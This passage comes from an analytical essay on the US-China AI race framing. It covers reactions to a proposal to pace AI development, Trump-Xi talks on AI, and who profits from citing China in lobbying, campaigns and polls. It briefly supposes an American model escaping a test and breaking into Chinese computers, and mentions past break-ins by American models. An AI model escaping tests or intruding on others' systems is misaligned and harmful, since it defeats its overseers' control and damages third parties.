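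Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said the same day that Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety. He too wanted some guardrails, but he called losing the American edge a "national security threat". Two days later he said that a moratorium would give China the advantage and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), includes the last two statements, which Reuters reported.

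Johnson was arguing against something Amodei had not proposed. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The companies Johnson trusted to regulate themselves had just said they couldn't do it without the government. Bessent came closer to Amodei's position, although he didn't explain how the government would hold the companies accountable.

Still, the critics identified a real weakness. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. His first step avoids the dilemma, because putting evaluators inside a company needn't slow it much. The second could shrink America's lead, depending on how strict the limits were, and the third depends on Beijing.

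Reactions in China were hostile. A Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Ma Jihua, an analyst quoted by Qi, saw the proposal as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from catching up and predicted, "No company will actually slow down". OpenAI began its pause four days later. The pause lasted less than two weeks, but it did interrupt the company's most important work.

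### What Trump and Xi wrote down, and what they only said

Trump and Xi met later in September. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported beforehand that experts expected no agreement to slow AI down. Neither government announced one. The United States did announce a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to an Axios article on the summit that month.

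The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. China's published account says both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This principle comes with no definition of control and no way to check whether either side is observing it.

Trump's "joint guardrails" and the agreement on military decisions that Bessent reported are known only from the two men's remarks. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. The two countries had put something narrower in writing in November 2024, when the American and Chinese accounts of a meeting between Biden and Xi both recorded that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

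None of this obliges either country to test a model, delay a release or slow down. It is also weak evidence that China would refuse such steps, because Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown before he met Xi. The incident channel may be the most useful result. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, officials in Washington would need to tell Beijing quickly that it was an accident, and Beijing would need a reason to believe them.

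## Who gains from the race framing

Trump, Speaker Johnson and Amodei disagreed in September 2026 about slowing AI down, but all three cited China. Many people who warn about losing to China would gain money or power from the policies they recommend. That doesn't make them wrong. British aircraft makers stood to profit from rearmament in the 1930s, when Germany was a real threat. But interested parties also exaggerate. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. Rendall and colleagues compare the tech industry's lobbying on China to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the policy exaggerated a foreign threat.

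When people benefit from making a claim, their word is weak evidence for or against it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is about to overtake the United States in frontier AI. If a neutral expert would say so 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, hearing it from the expert should raise the official's estimate to 80%. If a company that benefits from the claim would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, hearing it from the company should raise the estimate only to about 51%. The official would still have to look for better evidence.

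The proposed remedy also deserves scrutiny, because a real danger can usually be addressed in more than one way, and people with a stake in the choice tend to recommend the option that benefits them.

### How companies learned to cite China

American tech companies used China as an argument against regulation years before ChatGPT. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A photographer photographed his notes for the hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

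AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) collects cases in which national security or competition with China was used to argue against regulating tech companies. In 2021, for example, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former senior security officials sent a letter with a similar message, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations linked to or funded by big tech companies. The US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in opposing a federal privacy bill.

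The Biden administration rejected the antitrust version of the argument. Its 2021 order on competition said the answer to foreign monopolies "is not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". China was also policing its biggest companies. Its regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion that year for abusing its market power.

Military suppliers spread the framing too. After China published its 2017 plan, the defense contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the contest over AI to the space race. Eric Schmidt's federal commission later recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private group with the same leaders and aims. Schmidt has also invested in AI and military technology companies. But his commission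 warned that the concentration of AI in a few large companies threatened American competitiveness, a warning that didn't serve those companies' interests.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His conclusion fits the evidence on AGI better than the evidence on the wider competition, since China's State Council announced its own goal of leading the world in AI.

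### What the studies of this history looked at

*When the Chips Are Down*, a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the tech industry's use of the race framing. Transformer's article on how Silicon Valley sold the race to Washington is based on the study. The article's evidence comes from advertisements, essays, white papers, lobbying campaigns and testimony in which companies and investors invoked China. Examples chosen this way can show that many companies used the argument and what they wanted when they did, but not how often the same companies relied on other arguments or whether officials would have acted differently without the lobbying. Hashim is also Transformer's editor, so the study and the article are not independent.

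Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings were about regulation, journalism and elections rather than China, so they are a better test of whether witnesses raise national rivalry unprompted. Leach sorted passages of about three lines into themes and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American AI companies serve the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

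William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, opposed strict rules because he thought China had too many, and warned the senators against copying its state-driven regulation. Zuckerberg opposed strict rules for nearly the opposite reason, that China had fewer of them.

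Leach looked for these ideas using theories about how powerful groups shape what others believe, and quotes typical passages without counting how often each idea appeared. The share of industry witnesses is also unclear, because the paper gives 10 out of 16 participants in one place and a total of 21 witnesses in another. The study is good evidence that senators of both parties heard these ideas and that some repeated them, but not that the senators got them from industry. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who voiced concern about AI that reinforces the CCP's values, could have reached that view without OpenAI's influence.

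The industry's requests also changed. At the first of these hearings, in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. At Cruz's hearing two years later, he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as Abiri quotes him. At the same hearing, Cruz said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

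### What each group asked for, and what followed

One in four federal lobbyists now works on AI, according to a report cited in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' power to restrain AI. The table covers the groups that appear most often in arguments about China. Most of the figures come from Transformer. The last column lists events that happened around the same time as the lobbying or after it, but the lobbying didn't always cause them.

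| Group | Argument about China | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over the CCP's | Government money in 2017; in 2025, fewer state laws, more data centers, looser copyright rules | Many of the 2025 requests in the AI Action Plan; a Pentagon award of up to $200 million |
| Palantir and Scale AI | The country with the best military AI wins | More Pentagon spending on AI | Contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale |
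| Andreessen Horowitz | Chinese dominance is AI's greatest risk | No strict safety rules | The veto of California's SB 1047; a former partner in the White House |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | The free world's survival is at stake | A trillion-dollar build-out of compute and power | A fund of more than $1.5 billion |
| Nvidia | America wins by selling its technology | Looser chip controls | Licenses for H200 sales to China |
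| Data-center builders | The lead depends on compute and energy | Faster permits and more power | Federal help with both |
| Officials and legislators | China must not lead | Larger budgets, wider powers | A Pentagon AI budget request that rose from $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
| CSET, RAND and SCSP | China could overtake America | Chip controls, public research money | The 2022 chip controls; former staff in senior posts |

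OpenAI's earliest claim is the weakest in the table. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The New Yorker reported this in 2026, and Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* retells it. When officials asked for a source, Altman said, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. OpenAI later got billions from Microsoft instead.

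In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. The document opens by quoting Trump on sustaining America's "global dominance". By Transformer's count, it mentions China more than 30 times, and it invokes China in every policy proposal. OpenAI asked for faster construction of data centers, more use of AI in government, and freedom to train on copyrighted material.

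If Chinese developers train on books and articles without paying, American developers who have to pay are at a disadvantage. Congress could remove that disadvantage by letting developers use the material for free, which costs authors money, or by paying authors from public funds, which costs taxpayers. It could also decide that companies able to spend billions on chips can afford to pay authors. In its copyright request, OpenAI recommended free use, which costs it nothing, but its premise about China is compatible with all three options.

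The Action Plan left copyright rules unchanged but supported much of the rest of OpenAI's list. In October OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House that it was pleased with the plan and with an Energy Department step to streamline state-by-state processes that were slowing energy projects. By then the Pentagon had chosen OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for awards worth up to $200 million each, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites as a sign of the government's interest in military AI. Two of the companies had made themselves easier to hire by loosening their own rules on military work. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025.

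Endorsing the race framing doesn't guarantee the government's favor. Anthropic warns about China as strongly as any other developer, but the Pentagon still blacklisted it.

### Contractors, investors and builders

Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, has said that either America will own AI or its adversaries will. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant all spending, he was wrong, because private investors alone put about $67 billion into American AI companies that year and less than $8 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford's AI Index. He may have meant government or military spending, which is much harder to measure in China. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post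 telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

Scale's $249 million Pentagon deal dates from 2022, before that testimony, so Scale can't have won it because of the testimony. Palantir's $10 billion is probably the maximum value of a ten-year agreement with the Army in 2025, which merged 75 existing contracts, and the Army may spend much less. Both companies also sell products the military wants. The contracts give both companies a clear interest in the race framing, but are poor evidence that the framing helped win them.

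The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI and military technology companies, which would bear the cost of stricter rules. Its co-founder, Marc Andreessen, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Aschenbrenner, by contrast, published his prediction before he started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Betting money on the forecast is some evidence that he believes it, but it has also given him a reason to want other people to believe it.

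The data-center builders made their pitch at the White House the day after Trump's inauguration, when Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son joined him to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers. According to The Information, Altman has since returned to raising money for Democrats, which makes sense because OpenAI will need permits and electricity under any president.

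DeepSeek's R1 performed well with relatively little compute, which seemed to weaken the case for building more data centers. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors worried that efficient models would need fewer chips. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that American officials drew the opposite conclusion and called for more energy and faster construction. The officials may have been right, because people often use more of a technology when it gets cheaper. But if an expensive Chinese model and a cheap one are both reasons to build more American data centers, then news about Chinese models doesn't really determine whether to build them.

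### Officials, and the researchers who advise them

Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer why the framing appeals to politicians: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Members of Congress who agree on little else can vote together for a measure against China. Agencies gain budgets and legal powers, and a president can present a company's product launch as a national victory.

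The industry also has more personal ties to the administration. Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, from Scale AI. David Sacks had invested in Palantir and xAI. These ties help companies get policymakers' attention, but the companies want different things. Nvidia and its rivals' backers, for example, wanted different chip policies, so their donations could not have won all of them the policy they wanted.

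The Biden administration listened to a different group. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded both CSET and RAND, a large policy research organization. It also supported a program that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the 2022 chip controls largely to people who had passed through CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, Chhabra went to work there, and the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined the company in 2025.

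Researchers in this circle gain grants, influence and government jobs when officials take AGI seriously. They may also have gone into the field because they were already worried about AGI. CSET's work on the PLA suggests that the group wasn't only trying to alarm people, because it reported small budgets and short experiments that it could have left out.

### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test for catastrophic dangers in models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

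Safety tests cost little compared with training a frontier model, so the website's prediction depended on the bill causing long delays or making developers afraid of lawsuits. Some opponents feared lawsuits, especially over open-weight models, whose developers can't control what others do with them. That objection was serious, but it was more about legal liability than about China.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main stated reason was that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were. China may have mattered to him less than California's AI industry, which employs his constituents and pays state taxes. A year later he signed the milder SB 53.

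### The campaign to block state AI laws

OpenAI's March 2025 submission warned that a patchwork of state laws could give China an edge, according to Verdict. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". By then, Meta had published the Llama models, which DeepSeek used to build smaller versions of R1. Releasing their weights probably helped Chinese developers more directly than a disclosure law in California would.

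In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies couldn't compete with China while following fifty sets of rules. This argument has some force for a small company that sells in every state, but much less for a frontier developer, since very few states had passed laws on frontier models. Amodei, whose company makes the same case about China, opposed the ban as far too blunt without a federal standard to replace the state laws.

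The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and some senators wanted to keep state protections for children and musicians. Trump then tried to block state AI laws by executive order in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect the following month.

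### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

In August 2025 OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere.

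Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. An affiliated group ran ads, aimed at Democrats angry about deportations, that attacked his past work at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities. The donors evidently thought this attack would move those voters more than a warning about China would.

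The other side also has funding. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group also supports controls on chip exports to protect America's lead, so a voter could hear about the contest with China from both sides.

### One argument for opposite policies

Anthropic and Nvidia both assume that America should win the AI race, but they disagree about chip sales. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, and he wants tighter export controls. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

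Each company's position matches its interests. Tighter export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with Anthropic, and might also leave more chips for American customers. Looser controls give Nvidia more buyers, as happened when the Commerce Department began to approve H200 sales. Oracle, which rents out data centers full of these chips, also opposed the Biden administration's limits on chip sales abroad. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American tech companies had earned as much as they could from hardware controls, so they turned to exporting the whole American system of chips, data storage and models.

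Nvidia also promotes "sovereign AI", its term for countries building AI with their own data centers, data and workers. A government that wants to rely less on American cloud companies may therefore start by buying American chips.

In 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which it said would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That makes its concern about China more credible, though it doesn't settle whether chip controls are the right response. Because companies on both sides have a stake in the outcome, officials can at least expect each side to point out the weaknesses in the other's figures.

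### Who gains from denying the race

The Chinese government would benefit if Americans stopped believing in the race and lifted the chip controls. But its media don't consistently deny the competition. Xinhua, the state news agency, celebrated DeepSeek's R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front, according to Liu and Widder. It also said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold China back. When American executives proposed slowing down, Global Times interviewed experts who condemned zero-sum thinking. One of them, quoted by Qi, called the proposal a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not produced an overwhelming lead. Beijing would want Americans to think the controls had failed even if they hadn't, so its media's claims about them are very weak evidence. Engineers on the Chinese website Zhihu are more credible. Some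 cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

Chip sellers gain if officials stop believing that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, because that belief is the strongest reason to block chip sales to China. They don't need to deny that there is a race, and Nvidia doesn't. Companies that save money by using Chinese models also benefit if officials are less alarmed about the race.

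Opponents of data centers gain from denying the race. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) calls it a "myth" that could give big tech companies free rein to pollute. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) describes the fear of China as a way to persuade a critical public to accept the data center build-out. Food & Water Watch campaigns on water and energy, so it would have reason to oppose many of these projects even if the race were real.

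Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project claims that China is running a coordinated propaganda campaign to make Americans stop building data centers. His group gets money from Meta, which builds data centers. Beijing may well encourage such opposition, but that wouldn't make residents' complaints about their electricity bills less accurate.

Critics of the framing also have funders. Transformer's article discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation has therefore funded both research that shaped the chip controls and journalism that attacks the thinking behind them, which makes it hard to claim that it dictates a line on China. But it has consistently funded people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and who tend to favor rules that the race framing makes harder to pass. The AI Now Institute, which wants to limit the power of large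 tech companies, gets much of its money from foundations. Common Dreams relies on donations from its mostly left-wing readers.

Some people who notice the industry's motives still take the danger from China seriously. Lawfare, a website on law and security, describes how tech executives cited China to argue against regulation and antitrust cases, but it also finds "justifiable national security arguments" for export controls and bans on some Chinese technology.

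### Whether Americans are persuaded

Most Americans want the United States to stay ahead in AI, but not by giving up safety rules. In spring 2025, Gallup and SCSP, Schmidt's organization, surveyed more than 3,000 adults. About four in five said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% also wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. SCSP has promoted the race framing for years, so it had no reason to design a poll to produce this answer.

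An earlier poll found much the same but is weaker evidence. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked Americans to choose between a careful approach and moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution, according to Time. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. Both polls came before Mythos, Kimi K3 and the break-ins by American models, and people's answers may have changed since.

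On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked mostly about utility bills, water and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

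These votes don't measure national opinion on the race. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, and someone can want America to lead while hoping the data center goes to another county. Rejecting one project barely affects the national lead, but it spares the town all of the noise and the demand for water. If every town reasons this way, the effect on the lead could be large. An appeal to beat China doesn't change that tradeoff for any single town, but an offer to pay for new power lines might.
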